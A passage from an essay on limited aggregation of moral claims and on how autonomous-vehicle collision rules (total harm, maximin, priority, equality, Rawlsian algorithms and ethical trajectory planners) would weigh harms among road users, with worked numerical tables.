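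Scanlon's argument is still persuasive, because a life is far more than £10. But that explanation depends on the size of the addition. If anything could break a tie, then curing a stranger's sore throat would determine which of two dying people to save. Kamm denies that it should, and calls such small gains "irrelevant utilities". A tie-breaker therefore has to be serious enough, and we can apply the same idea to choices that aren't ties.

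### Voorhoeve's procedure

The result is limited aggregation, the view that claims may be added up only if each is strong enough compared with the strongest claim against it. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned it into a procedure called Aggregate Relevant Claims. It applies when no option satisfies everyone's claims, and it has three steps:

1. A claim is stronger the more help would improve the person's well-being, and the worse off the person would be without it.
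2. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
3. The right option satisfies the largest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

The second step needs a cut-off. If it is half the strongest opposing claim, only claims of 50 or more count against a death.

| Competing with one death (100) | Simple total | Total of relevant claims | Who gets help |
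|---|---|---|---|
| One paraplegia | 60 | 60 | The dying person |
| Two paraplegias | 120 | 120 | The two people facing paraplegia |
| Eleven broken legs | 110 | 0 | The dying person |
| A thousand broken legs | 10,000 | 0 | The dying person |

Many people want to say that numbers matter when the harms are fairly close in severity, but that no number of minor injuries outweighs a life.

Voorhoeve justifies a cut-off by appealing to sympathy. A claim counts if an outsider could sympathise with the claimant's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Most of us could sympathise with someone who kept the use of her legs instead of saving a stranger's life, but not with someone who let the stranger die to avoid a headache. If even the headache sufferer couldn't decently put herself first, she has little reason to complain when a rescuer saves the stranger instead.

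This test less clearly excludes broken legs. Many people would forgive someone who wouldn't break her own leg to save a stranger's life. If they are right, a broken leg is relevant to a death, and eleven broken legs outweigh the death after all. The cut-off therefore depends on how much morality can demand of people, which is at least as controversial as aggregation.

Another way to protect the dying person is to add up every claim but cap the total, so that broken legs never amount to more than, say, 90. Steuwer objects that each additional person then matters less than the one before. Near the cap, sparing one more person a serious injury is worth almost nothing, and curing somebody's headache could be worth more.

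### When an equal addition reverses the verdict

Suppose losing a hand counts as 35 and paraplegia counts as 60. A rescuer can save either one person from paraplegia or two people from each losing a hand, which together count as 70. Since 35 is more than half of 60, both smaller claims are relevant, and together they outweigh the larger one. Then the rescuer learns that each group also includes someone who is about to die.

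| | First group | Second group | Who gets help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 35 + 35 = 70 | Second group |
| After | 100 + 60 = 160 | 100, with both 35s ignored | First group |

The additions are identical, but the verdict reverses because the opposing death raises the cut-off to 50, which excludes the lost hands but not the paraplegia.

Patrick Tomlin found worse cases of this kind in *On Limited Aggregation*. He noticed that earlier examples nearly always gave everyone within a group identical claims, which hid an ambiguity in Voorhoeve's second step. The step could require a claim to be close enough to the strongest claim on the other side, or to the strongest claim anywhere in the choice.

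On the first reading, two paraplegias (60 each) outweigh one death (100). But if one person who will lose a hand (35) joins the side facing death, and a million such people join the side facing paraplegia, the side facing death wins by 135 to 120. The single lost hand counts because the strongest claim against it is 60, but the million don't because they face a claim of 100.

The second reading treats all the lost hands alike but fails elsewhere. Four people about to lose a hand, whose claims total 140, outweigh two facing paraplegia, whose claims total 120. If a dying person with a claim of 100 joins the four, their claims no longer count because they are too weak compared with the strongest claim in either group. The dying person's claim then loses to the other group's by 100 to 120. Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew that is heading to a group like the first when it reports that someone there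 is also dying, and its ethics adviser tells it to turn around.

Each reading breaks a rule that is very hard to give up. The first gives equal claims unequal weight, and under the second, adding a claim to a group can weaken that group's case. Tomlin tried two more complicated cut-offs, found that both still had the second fault, and suspects that no cut-off avoids both. Simply adding up the claims avoids both faults, as does always satisfying the strongest claim.

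An older objection requires three groups. John Halstead pressed a version of it in *The Numbers Always Count* (2016), as Derek Parfit and Alastair Norcross had before him. With the same figures, two paraplegias outweigh one death, and four lost hands outweigh two paraplegias, but one death outweighs four lost hands, so the rescuer's choices form a cycle. Adding a third group can also change the choice between the other two. A rescuer choosing only between paraplegias and lost hands helps the people losing hands, but switches to the people facing paraplegia if the dying person becomes a third option.

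Kamm and Voorhoeve reply that the dying person isn't an irrelevant extra option, because letting her die would disrespect her if the competing claims were much weaker than hers, but not if they were close enough to it. Kamm counts quadriplegia as close enough to death, but not paraplegia. Tomlin accepts this reply but points out that it can't defend the lifeboat's adviser, because turning away from a dying person and the people beside her doesn't show respect for her.

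### Horton's dilemma

Defenders responded by comparing claims in stages, and Tomlin and Van Gils worked out a version of this themselves. A rescuer first asks whether enough relevant claims match the strongest claim, then moves on to the next strongest, and so on. This prevents the reversal above because the two deaths match each other, and the two lost hands then outweigh the paraplegia as before.

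Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) poses a dilemma for the whole approach. The version below starts with a choice between preventing one death and preventing the loss of twenty hands, then adds people facing paraplegia to each group.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | One death (100) | Twenty lost hands (700, but irrelevant to a death) |
| Added later | Ten paraplegias (600) | Two paraplegias (120) |

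The first group wins at the start and then gains five times as many people as the second. But if the rescuer works down from the strongest claim, the second group's two paraplegias outweigh the death, and its twenty lost hands then outweigh the first group's ten paraplegias. The second group therefore wins, which is the first horn of the dilemma.

A rescuer who avoids this problem by helping the first group faces a second one. If the same people are divided between two separate choices, two paraplegias outweigh one death, and twenty lost hands outweigh ten paraplegias. The rescuer would therefore help the second group's members in both separate choices, but helps the first group when the choices are combined.

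Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, agrees that the first horn is devastating but thinks it can be avoided. He matches each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. The second group's paraplegias are then matched with the first group's paraplegias, so nothing is left to outweigh the death, and the first group wins. This also gives people better explanations, because a patient can more easily accept losing to others with the same injury than to people with a lesser one.

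By pairing the groups differently, Hart shows that the second horn is unavoidable. One death outweighs twenty lost hands, and ten paraplegias outweigh two. The first group now contains both winners. Any view that accepts all four verdicts must let some pair of winners lose when combined. Hart doesn't find this alarming, because combining things often changes their value. For example, a football team with better individual players can lose to one that plays well together.

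Horton replied to this kind of defence with a case involving two pairs of buttons, each pair offering one of the separate choices. On the view he was criticising, someone whose arms were just too short to reach both pairs at once should press the two winning buttons in turn, but with slightly longer arms she could permissibly press the two losing buttons together. Hart answers that arm length is irrelevant. However fast she presses the buttons, she faces two decisions if she remains free to choose either button in the second pair, and only one if her first choice restricts the second.

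This seems right for the buttons. But it means that a limited aggregator must know where one decision ends and the next begins before deciding whom to help, which would be awkward for a car that replans every half-second.

### Defences since 2020

Steuwer kept the stages but let anyone with a strong claim veto claims too weak to compare with it, if counting those claims would prevent their rescue. The lifeboat stays on course because the dying person has no reason to veto the claims of the people beside her. The veto also prevents a sore throat from determining which of two people is saved.

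However, the veto brings back the first reversal. The dying person's claim in the first group stops the two lost hands from counting, so the paraplegia determines which group the rescuer should save. Steuwer accepts a result of this kind and argues that the addition has changed what the rescuer can say to the people who lose. Without the veto, someone would die because of claims that are slight next to hers. This answer is coherent, but somebody dies whichever group the rescuer helps. The rescuer can only choose whom else to save, and the claims of the people about to lose a hand had already outweighed the claim of the person facing paraplegia. Hart also thinks a version of Horton's first horn defeats the hybrid view.

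Horton (2020) went further in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, using cases involving risk to argue that no adequate view of this type is possible. Wu argues in *Aggregation and Reductio* that risk isn't essential to the argument, since riskless cases with several decisions produce the same conflict. Wu blames the principles about choice over time that the argument relies on, and gives independent reasons to reject them.

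Other defenders have changed the view's foundations. In *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, Liao and Lim (2024) propose a threshold approach. With a fixed cut-off of 30, for example, lost hands would count whether or not anyone was dying, so the equal additions could not reverse the verdict. But if claims above the cut-off always came first, no number of people facing a harm of 29 could outweigh one person facing a harm of 31. In *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, Zhang (2024) tries to make numbers matter through the claims each person can make on their own behalf, without counting people directly.

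Some critics think the intuitions behind the view are unreliable, because nobody can imagine a billion headaches. Mann (2026) defends the view against this objection and develops versions for more complicated cases. The objection has little force in road safety, where the numbers are small. Adding up the harms with the figures above would justify sacrificing a life to prevent eleven broken legs, and anyone can picture eleven people on a minibus.

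### What surveys have found

In *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, Luptakova and Voorhoeve asked a representative sample of 389 people in the UK to make choices of this kind. Most of those who consistently prioritized the more severe harm rejected unlimited aggregation. Voorhoeve had earlier reported a survey in which a substantial majority shared the intuitions behind limited aggregation.

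In the UK sample, 44% of respondents did not always put the more severe harm first, even when the groups were the same size. Philosophers on every side of this debate assume that the more severe harm should come first in such cases. This is a problem for anyone who wants public opinion to determine what a car or a hospital does. The responses are some evidence against simply adding up claims, but they don't clearly support Voorhoeve's procedure, and no survey can remove the reversals.

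### Hospital budgets and collisions

Voorhoeve regards a Dutch proposal to stop public funding for very minor ailments, however cheap the treatment, as an application of his view. Tomlin doubts that such decisions involve competing claims in the required sense. Suppose a hospital has $1 million, two patients need operations that cost $500,000 each, and a billion people each need a headache pill that costs a tenth of a cent. Any two of these people can both get treatment, so no single claim excludes another, and the conflict is over the budget as a whole.

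This matters because a cut-off can then protect someone who doesn't need protection. If a cheap drug will save the only dying patient, her claim might still exclude thousands of cheap treatments for lost hands. The hospital would then spend the rest of its money on a few very expensive treatments for paraplegia, even though it could save her either way.

A collision is a better fit, because each manoeuvre protects one group of people and endangers another. But the people in a group seldom face identical harms, so mixed groups like Tomlin's are common in traffic. If the strongest claim in any group sets the cut-off, a car could behave like the lifeboat. It might be steering away from four pedestrians, detect a fifth with them who would be killed, and then steer towards all five.

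In the fast crash in Evans and colleagues' 2020 paper, with three people in the car and two in the Citroën, the choice of what to hit depends heavily on how harms are aggregated. Hitting the Citroën is the worst option on all the methods below, which leaves the wall and the young pedestrian. Using the expected harms given earlier, hitting the wall instead of the pedestrian adds 10.18 to each passenger's harm. Hitting the pedestrian instead of the wall adds 11 to her harm and 1.68 to that of each person in the Citroën. The results below ignore valences and assume that everyone in a vehicle faces the same harm.

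| Method | Comparison | The car hits |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Pedestrian's 11 against a passenger's 10.18 | The wall |
| Limited aggregation | Pedestrian's 11 against 30.54 for three passengers | The pedestrian |
| Sum of harm, person by person | 23.31 for the pedestrian, 39.49 for the wall | The pedestrian |
| Sum of harm, each vehicle counted once | 16.71 for the pedestrian, 14.21 for the wall | The wall |

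A programmer could produce either sum by accident, because the paper gives one figure for each vehicle. If the programmer counts each person separately, a car with one passenger would hit the wall, and the same car with two would hit the pedestrian. The pairwise result also depends on what the method compares. If it compares the total harm each person faces rather than the difference the car can make, the passenger's 12.64 narrowly exceeds the pedestrian's 12.57.

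In their 2020 paper, Evans and colleagues say that their theory borrows restrictions from contractualism which "prevent the aggregation of claims". Their 2023 chapter doesn't repeat this, and one of its decision rules minimises the sum of everyone's expected harm, weighted by valence. A single theory can't both prevent aggregation and include that rule. Even the 2020 paper considers numbers in one respect, since it gives preference to whichever group has more members with a high valence.

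The two can be reconciled if the ban on aggregation belongs to particular profiles and not to the theory as a whole. In both publications, human designers choose the profile, and the later one presents its rules as alternatives. This is probably the most charitable reading, but it gives up a guarantee that was important in the 2020 paper, that several smaller claims won't outweigh a lone pedestrian's. She has that protection only if the designers choose a profile that provides it.

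Designers who want to avoid the reversals could use a plain sum with a much steeper scale. If death counted 100,000, paraplegia 60,000 and a broken leg 10, two paraplegias would still outweigh a death, but so would more than 10,000 broken legs, which is more than any car crash causes. The scale would still have to give up one of the three verdicts in Halstead's circle, because a sum can't rank outcomes in a circle. It would also change how the car treats small risks. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone would count as much as certainly breaking another person's leg.

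## Rules that minimise total harm, protect the worst off or equalise it

Before a car can add up harms, compare them or even them out, its software needs a number for each person under each manoeuvre. Evans and colleagues calculate that number in two steps in their 2023 chapter. The first step gives the harm to road user *k* if a particular collision happens:

*h*ₖ = *c*ₖ × |*v*_after − *v*_before|

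The part between the bars is the size of the change in the person's velocity during the crash. The vulnerability constant, *c*ₖ, depends on the types of road user involved and on how they collide. The second step turns this into expected harm by weighting each possible outcome by its probability:

*H*ₖ = Σ *p*(outcome | manoeuvre) × *h*ₖ(outcome)

*Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (De Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020), an earlier conference paper by the same group, calculates the velocity after a crash by treating the two vehicles as a single mass that keeps their combined momentum. The paper's driverless car weighs 2,185 kilograms with a passenger on board, and the oncoming car weighs 1,145. If they meet head-on at 10 metres per second each, the wreck moves at about 3.1 metres per second in the heavier car's direction. People in the heavier car therefore change speed by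 6.9 metres per second and people in the lighter one by 13.1. If both constants are 1 and the collision has an 80% chance of happening, the expected harms are 5.5 and 10.5. The people in the lighter car face greater expected harm because their car weighs less, even before anyone chooses a moral rule.

A designer can use such numbers to compare the three manoeuvres. Manoeuvre A puts an expected harm of 60 on the pedestrian and none on anyone else. B puts 10 on the passenger, 30 on the cyclist and 35 on the pedestrian, and C puts 40 on each of them. Each rule below selects the manoeuvre with the lowest score.

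| Rule | Score | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | Σ *H*ₖ | 60 | 75 | 120 | A |
| Maximin | Largest *H*ₖ | 60 | 35 | 40 | B |
| Priority | Σ *H*ₖ² | 3,600 | 2,225 | 4,800 | B |
| Strict equality | Largest *H*ₖ minus smallest | 60 | 25 | 0 | C |

### Total harm, and a weight for the pedestrian

Evans and colleagues take the total-harm rule from John Stuart Mill's principle that actions are right in proportion as they promote happiness and wrong as they produce its opposite. A point of harm counts the same whoever suffers it, so nobody can complain that their injury counted for less. If the estimates are good, the rule should also lead to less injury overall than any other rule applied to the same crashes.

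The sum doesn't show who bears the harm, though. Evans and colleagues say that in some situations the rule can look almost like targeting one road user to save all the others. Manoeuvre A is a fair example.

Valence weights can correct for this. If the pedestrian has a weight of *w* and everyone else has a weight of 1, the score for A is 60*w* and the score for B is 40 + 35*w*. B wins when *w* is above 1.6.

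The chapter suggests setting such weights by first agreeing on the right result in a collection of standard cases, then searching for the weights that reproduce those results. This would make the car's behaviour consistent, but the formula couldn't justify the verdicts used to build it. The weights would also apply to cases that nobody had discussed. If a panel preferred B and so gave pedestrians a weight of 1.7, a car choosing between a pedestrian facing 25 and a cyclist facing 40 would hit the cyclist, because 25 × 1.7 is 42.5, which is more than 40. The panel would have chosen the weight to stop one person from bearing too much, but the rule would favour pedestrians even when they would be harmed less.

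### Maximin and the priority view

Maximin protects whoever would be worst off, regardless of whether that person is walking or riding. Its moral appeal is close to that of Scanlon's test. But it ignores every harm below the largest. Suppose the car could also make manoeuvre D, which gives the pedestrian a harm of 36 and harms nobody else. Maximin still selects B, which spares the pedestrian one point but gives the cyclist 30 and the passenger 10.

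The rule that Evans and colleagues base on Rawls minimises the largest expected harm, but only among manoeuvres that keep everyone else's harm below a danger threshold, such as the level that carries a certain probability of serious injury. With a threshold of 32, this rule selects B. With a threshold of 25, it excludes B because the cyclist faces 30, and C because everyone faces 40. That leaves A, where the passenger and the cyclist face no harm but the pedestrian faces 60, the highest figure in the table, even though the rule is meant to help the worst off. The chapter adds that most of the detailed crash data needed to set the threshold are in private databases, so many engineers would have to guess it.

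The priority view avoids both results. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If everyone starts out equally well off, squaring the harms is a simple way to express this. Reducing a harm from 60 to 59 lowers the score by 119, while reducing one from 10 to 9 lowers it by only 19, so the rule ranks B above A. But it also ranks D (1,296) above B (2,225), because sparing the pedestrian one point of harm doesn't outweigh sparing other people 40 points.

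There is no special reason to square the harms rather than use another exponent. An exponent of 1 gives the total-harm rule, and as the exponent grows, the largest harm dominates the sum and the rule approaches maximin. In the original table, the choice changes from A to B at an exponent of about 1.3. Critics can fairly call any particular exponent arbitrary, but using one lets people discuss their disagreement by asking how many points of harm to someone facing 10 would balance one point for someone facing 60.

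The priority view also allows enough small harms to outweigh a grave one. If harms are squared before they are added, 101 people facing 6 each outweigh one person facing 60. With a plain sum, 11 people are enough. Anyone who thinks that no number of minor injuries should outweigh a grave one has to reject both rules or restrict which harms the rules count.

### Equal harm and levelling down

The case for equality is that people who face a danger together should bear it equally, and that a car shouldn't single anyone out. Strict equality therefore requires manoeuvre C, although everyone fares better under B.

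Derek Parfit called this kind of problem the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, C must still be better than B in at least one respect. The objection is especially awkward here because the pedestrian, whose high figure in B made the inequality seem unfair, is also worse off in C.

Egalitarians usually reply that equality is only one of several things that matter. They can consistently say that C is better in one way but worse overall. In software, however, equality becomes a weight, and if that weight is large enough, the car chooses C.

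Another reply, de Moura and colleagues' version of a Rawlsian rule, uses equality as a starting point. The car first finds the manoeuvre that spreads expected harm most evenly, measured by the standard deviation. It then looks for one that lowers the largest harm without leaving anyone else worse off than under the first. In the table, the rule starts from C and moves to B, because everybody gains. It can't move on to A, where the pedestrian's harm would rise to 60. This seems to keep most of what is attractive about equality, since any departure from equal shares of harm has to benefit the people who accept the larger shares.

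### A formula that scores equal harm at zero

Evans and colleagues also give a separate egalitarian rule, inspired by Broome's argument that a better distribution can be good in itself. The car selects the manoeuvre with the lowest value of

Σ *w*ₖ × varₖ × *H*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is the weight for a person's valence and varₖ is a "variance" that measures disparity. The chapter doesn't state exactly what each person's variance is measured from. If the variance is the squared distance between that person's expected harm and the average for everyone in the same manoeuvre, the formula has a serious flaw, because any manoeuvre in which everybody faces the same harm scores zero. C scores zero, but so would a manoeuvre that killed all three people and another that hurt nobody. Weighting by valence makes no difference, since each weight is multiplied by zero.

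The 2020 conference paper shows that the group did use the formula this way. De Moura and colleagues ran an unweighted version in a simulation and listed the expected harms and final scores for five manoeuvres. Scores calculated from distances to the average match all five listed scores to within 0.3, about the error rounding would produce.

In the simulation, two pedestrians step into the road, the driverless car moves into the opposite lane to avoid them, and another car appears there. Two of the listed manoeuvres steer the same way, but one also accelerates the car.

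| | Driverless car | First pedestrian | Oncoming car | Second pedestrian | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 0.385 | 4.69 | 0.735 | 0 | 50.00 |
| Accelerate | 0.431 | 4.91 | 0.824 | 4.60 | 46.05 |

Under the egalitarian rule, the simulated car accelerates. This is a case of levelling down, in which equality improves although all four road users fare worse. Total expected harm nearly doubles, from 5.81 to 10.77, and most of the improvement in the rule's score comes from putting the second pedestrian in as much danger as the first.

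De Moura and colleagues noticed that the egalitarian rule had worse consequences than the other two they tested, and suggested that a measure other than variance might help. The 2023 chapter proposes using the distance from the average instead of its square. This wouldn't solve the problem, because equal harms would still score zero as long as the rule multiplies harm by inequality. A rule that added the two would at least reflect how badly people were hurt. Adding the gap between the highest and lowest harms to the total, for instance, gives 120 for A, 100 for B and 120 for C, so B wins. If the rule multiplied the gap by more than 1.8 first, C would win again.

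The same simulation is one of the few that compare different rules side by side. The car hit a pedestrian under all three, at 3.1 metres per second under the total-harm rule, 4 under the Rawlsian rule and 4.5 under the egalitarian one. The impact was therefore slowest under the rule with the least explicit concern for the worst off. This is weak evidence about which rule would do best in general, because it comes from one low-speed scenario with the same vulnerability constant for everyone. It does suggest that a rule's name is a poor guide to how a car using it will behave.

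### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), Derek Leben proposed that cars use maximin directly. Rawls imagined people choosing rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position in society they would occupy, and argued that they would protect whoever ended up in the worst position. Leben applies this reasoning to the people in a crash. In *Ethics for Robots*, he justifies drawing on Rawls more broadly by arguing that moral theories are attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested beings.

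Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a detailed blog summary of Leben's article, describes the steps:

1. Estimate each person's probability of survival under each action.
2. Find the lowest probability under each action, and choose the action for which that figure is highest.
3. If actions tie, set the tied figures aside and compare the next lowest. If nothing separates the actions, choose at random.

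Rawls's own theory has no equivalent of the third step, which Leben added so that the algorithm would always give an answer.

In the blog's example, a car can either slow down and still hit four pedestrians, or swerve into a wall and probably kill its only passenger. The last column below is the sum of everyone's probability of dying.

| Action | Passenger's survival | Each pedestrian's survival | Expected deaths |
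|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.99 | 0.05 | 3.81 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

The algorithm slows down, because a 5% chance of survival is better than a 1% chance. It would do the same with 400 pedestrians. If the two probabilities changed places, the car would swerve. The difference of four percentage points is probably smaller than the error in any estimate a car could make before a crash, so that error could decide which group the car hits.

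One of the three objections Leben discusses is that survival isn't all that matters, since a young person may lose more years of life than an old one. He replies that designers could include quality-adjusted life years, a measure that health economists use. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that the car would need to know everyone's score, perhaps from a device that people had to carry, which would have major social drawbacks.

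Another objection is that the algorithm rewards people for being fragile. The passenger in the example is spared only because the wall is slightly deadlier than the car, so people might have less reason to protect themselves. This resembles the problem with motorcycle helmets, but it seems minor because crashes of this kind are rare and a seat belt helps in all the others.

The last objection is that the algorithm lets more people die. Leben answers that the result would seem less strange to someone who didn't know which of the five people they would be, and that every rule has counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. The second point is true, but it gives no reason to prefer this rule to one with fewer counterintuitive results.

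In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Keeling (2018) rejects Leben's answer. One good reason to side with Keeling is that Rawls himself thought maximin was sensible only under unusual conditions. The person choosing must have no reliable knowledge of the probabilities. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, an essay critical of Rawls, quotes two other conditions: the person cares "very little, if anything" about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the rejected alternatives have outcomes that "one can hardly accept".

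A crash fits these conditions badly. Leben's algorithm takes probabilities as its input, so they can't be unknown. The guaranteed minimum is a 5% chance of survival, and almost anyone would care a great deal about having a 99% chance instead. Both actions leave somebody very likely to die, so the third condition gives no reason to prefer slowing down.

Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people would have about a 24% chance of surviving if the car slowed down and a 79% chance if it swerved. The economist John Harsanyi reasoned from equal chances to a theorem in favour of adding up welfare, while Rawls denied that people behind the veil could assume such chances. Weithman defends a restriction of this kind in *Avoiding Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, arguing that people behind the veil are choosing fundamental principles of justice. But he allows that an account using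 equal chances may suit some other distributive questions. Choosing a rule for collisions looks like one of those questions, so Leben can't easily use this defence of Rawls.

This doesn't prove that maximin is wrong for cars. Someone might still accept it without appealing to the veil of ignorance, because they think the worst-off person has the strongest claim. But they would have to explain to three or four pedestrians why the passenger's extra four percentage points mattered more than their lives, which is much harder than defending B over A in the table.

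### A planner that combines the principles

Engineers have mostly avoided choosing a single rule. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents an open-source planner that combines several. The planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one creates for each road user. It rejects paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk if an alternative exists. It then gives each remaining path a penalty score, follows the one with the lowest score and repeats the process at the next time step. For example, the car stays behind a cyclist when overtaking would be too dangerous.

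Each path's penalty score includes a weighted sum of three measures of harm and risk. The first is the average risk across all road users, which stands in for total harm. The second is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. The third is the greatest possible harm to anyone, raised to a power of at least 1. The figures below apply these measures to the three manoeuvres, assuming that every harm is certain and the power is 1.

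| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Average difference between two people | 40 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Greatest harm | 60 | 35 | 40 |
| Sum with equal weights | 120 | 76.7 | 80 |

B wins narrowly. If equality had more than 1.2 times the weight of the other two measures, the planner would choose C and level everyone down. Combining principles therefore reduces the conflict between them but does not remove it. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) mentions a published criticism of the planner by Kirchmair and Paulo, who objected that some of its principles are out of context and can directly oppose each other.

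The planner's version of maximin uses the greatest possible harm regardless of its probability, so a tiny chance of a fatal collision counts as much in the maximin term as a near certainty. Geisslinger and colleagues introduced the exponent to compensate for this. Since they measure harm on a scale from 0 to 1, the exponent makes the term smaller, but it shrinks likely and unlikely harms of the same severity equally. Ordinary maximin, applied to expected harm, doesn't have this problem.

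A fourth principle reduces the weight of a person's risk in the average, though never to zero, if that person is responsible for it, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Drivers of heavy vehicles count as slightly responsible however well they behave.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. The other road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test.

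Among the 100 highest risks for each group, both planners that considered risk produced lower risks than the standard one. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner shifted some risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the people in the car, and the risk to pedestrians and cyclists fell by more than the risk to the car's occupants rose. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than the occupants, because the same collision hurts them more. In simulated accidents, total harm to everyone outside the car was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners, although there were few accidents to compare.

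This is good evidence that a car can protect other people while making its passengers only slightly less safe. But the researchers gave all the principles equal weight throughout, so the test compares concern for others with selfishness. It can't show whether the benefit came from minimising total harm, maximin or equality.

### Learning to limit risk

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) used the same three measures to train a driving agent by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error. The agent earned rewards for making progress and driving smoothly, but had to keep a running total of ethical cost below a fixed limit. Because dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, the training method replayed them more often than uneventful driving.

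The researchers trained the agent on 1,300 scenarios recorded from real traffic by Waymo, the driverless taxi company, and tested it on 75 new ones. They trained a selfish version in the same way, with a risk penalty that covered only the car's own risk. A standard agent lost points for collisions but had no risk penalty.

| Agent | Cost limit | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
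| Standard | None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

The ethical agent was safer for other people than the selfish agent at every limit. At the two stricter limits it was also safer for its own passengers, which Li and Okhrin attribute to cooperative driving. A car that leaves room for others is less likely to crash. The standard agent tried to squeeze past a cyclist on a narrow road with heavy oncoming traffic, while the ethical agent waited behind. At one junction the ethical agent had priority but gave way to a turning car, while the standard agent crashed into it.

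If this held generally, claims to safety would compete much less than philosophers suppose, but the result may come from the limit set on each agent's cost. Each agent only had to keep its cost below that limit, not minimise its risk, so the selfish agent had little reason to become any safer once it had done so. The ethical cost includes more things, so the same limit may have been stricter for the ethical agent and made it drive more cautiously. A planner that fully minimised its own risk would face no more risk than one with a different aim.

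The results also varied a lot between scenarios. At the strictest limit, the ethical agent's average risk to others was 0.071, with a standard deviation of 0.074. The researchers estimated risks to pedestrians and cyclists using those road users' recorded future movements with random noise added, information a car on the road wouldn't have.

### Risk from other people's point of view

Tolksdorf and colleagues used a planner that minimises both risk and deviations from its intended route and speed, and found the trade-off again. They also changed how the car estimates risk to others. Two road users can face different risks from the same encounter because one would be hurt more, or because one can see less. For example, a driver with a car in their blind spot can't predict what it will do, even if the car's sensors track that driver perfectly.

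The researchers' planner can minimise the risk to its own car, the risk to others as the car estimates it from their positions, or the average of the two, which they call collective risk. They tested it in 683 scenarios, 547 at T-junctions and the rest in merging or motorway traffic. They repeated the scenarios with different assumptions about how well other drivers could predict the car.

The collective setting reduced the risk to every other road user by between 8.4% and 22.3% compared with the egoistic setting, and raised the car's own risk by between 7.5% and 8.7%. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned in front of an approaching vehicle, while the collective one stopped and let it pass. The car merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict it easily, but otherwise slowed down and took a larger gap further back.

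The purely altruistic setting did worst on overall risk because it put the car in much more danger without making others consistently much safer than the collective setting did. This is a reason to be cautious about having a car simply put everyone else first.

The percentages have different baselines, so they don't directly show how much harm the car took on for each unit it spared others. The other vehicles also didn't react to the car, and the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because good models of what drivers expect are still rare. Both limits affect the size of the benefit more than its direction.

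Collective risk is a total-harm rule, because averaging the car's risk with everyone else's amounts to adding up all the risks, with each vehicle counted once. The rule has no separate term for the worst-off person, so it could still favour manoeuvre A if the alternative spread a larger total risk over several people.

The researchers set the balance in all three projects. Tolksdorf and colleagues weighted the car and the others equally, and Li and Okhrin gave their three principles 3.33 points each. Geisslinger and colleagues describe their equal weights as only an example and think the real ones should come from a social consensus among all road users. They also suggest that users might choose their own settings. These two proposals could easily conflict, because passengers have a personal reason to prefer a car that protects them however much that harms others, and the cyclist in front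 of it has no say in the setting.

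## Giving shares or chances in proportion to claims

Maximin, the total-harm rule and their rivals each select one manoeuvre, and whoever loses gets nothing for having had a claim. John Broome thinks this is unfair if the claim was a good one. He holds that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Equal claims should get equal satisfaction and stronger claims more, but weaker claims should still get some. Piller quotes Broome's warning not to take "proportion" too precisely. Broome's main concern is that a strong claim shouldn't simply override a weaker one.

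Satisfying claims in proportion can conflict with satisfying them in full. Suppose a man owes 20 to one friend and 60 to another, and has exactly 80. The first friend needs the money badly, which makes her claim twice as strong. To satisfy the claims in proportion to their strength, he would have to pay her in full, pay the other friend half and keep 30. Broome avoids this result by positing a separate duty to satisfy claims. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, criticises Broome for leaving that duty out of fairness. Both can agree that the man should pay out all 80.

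### Four ways to divide 200 units

Broome's thesis is easiest to apply when people can split the good. According to Thomson, the formal study of such cases began in earnest with Barry O'Neill's 1982 work, which set out the claims problem described earlier, where each claim is an amount. Suppose someone dies and leaves 200 to pay three creditors, who claim 100, 200 and 300.

| Rule | Claim of 100 | Claim of 200 | Claim of 300 | Idea |
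|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 | The same fraction of each claim |
| Equal awards | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | The same amount each, up to the full claim |
| Equal losses | 0 | 50 | 150 | The same shortfall each, but no award below zero |
| Talmud | 50 | 75 | 75 | An equal split of whatever two people both claim |

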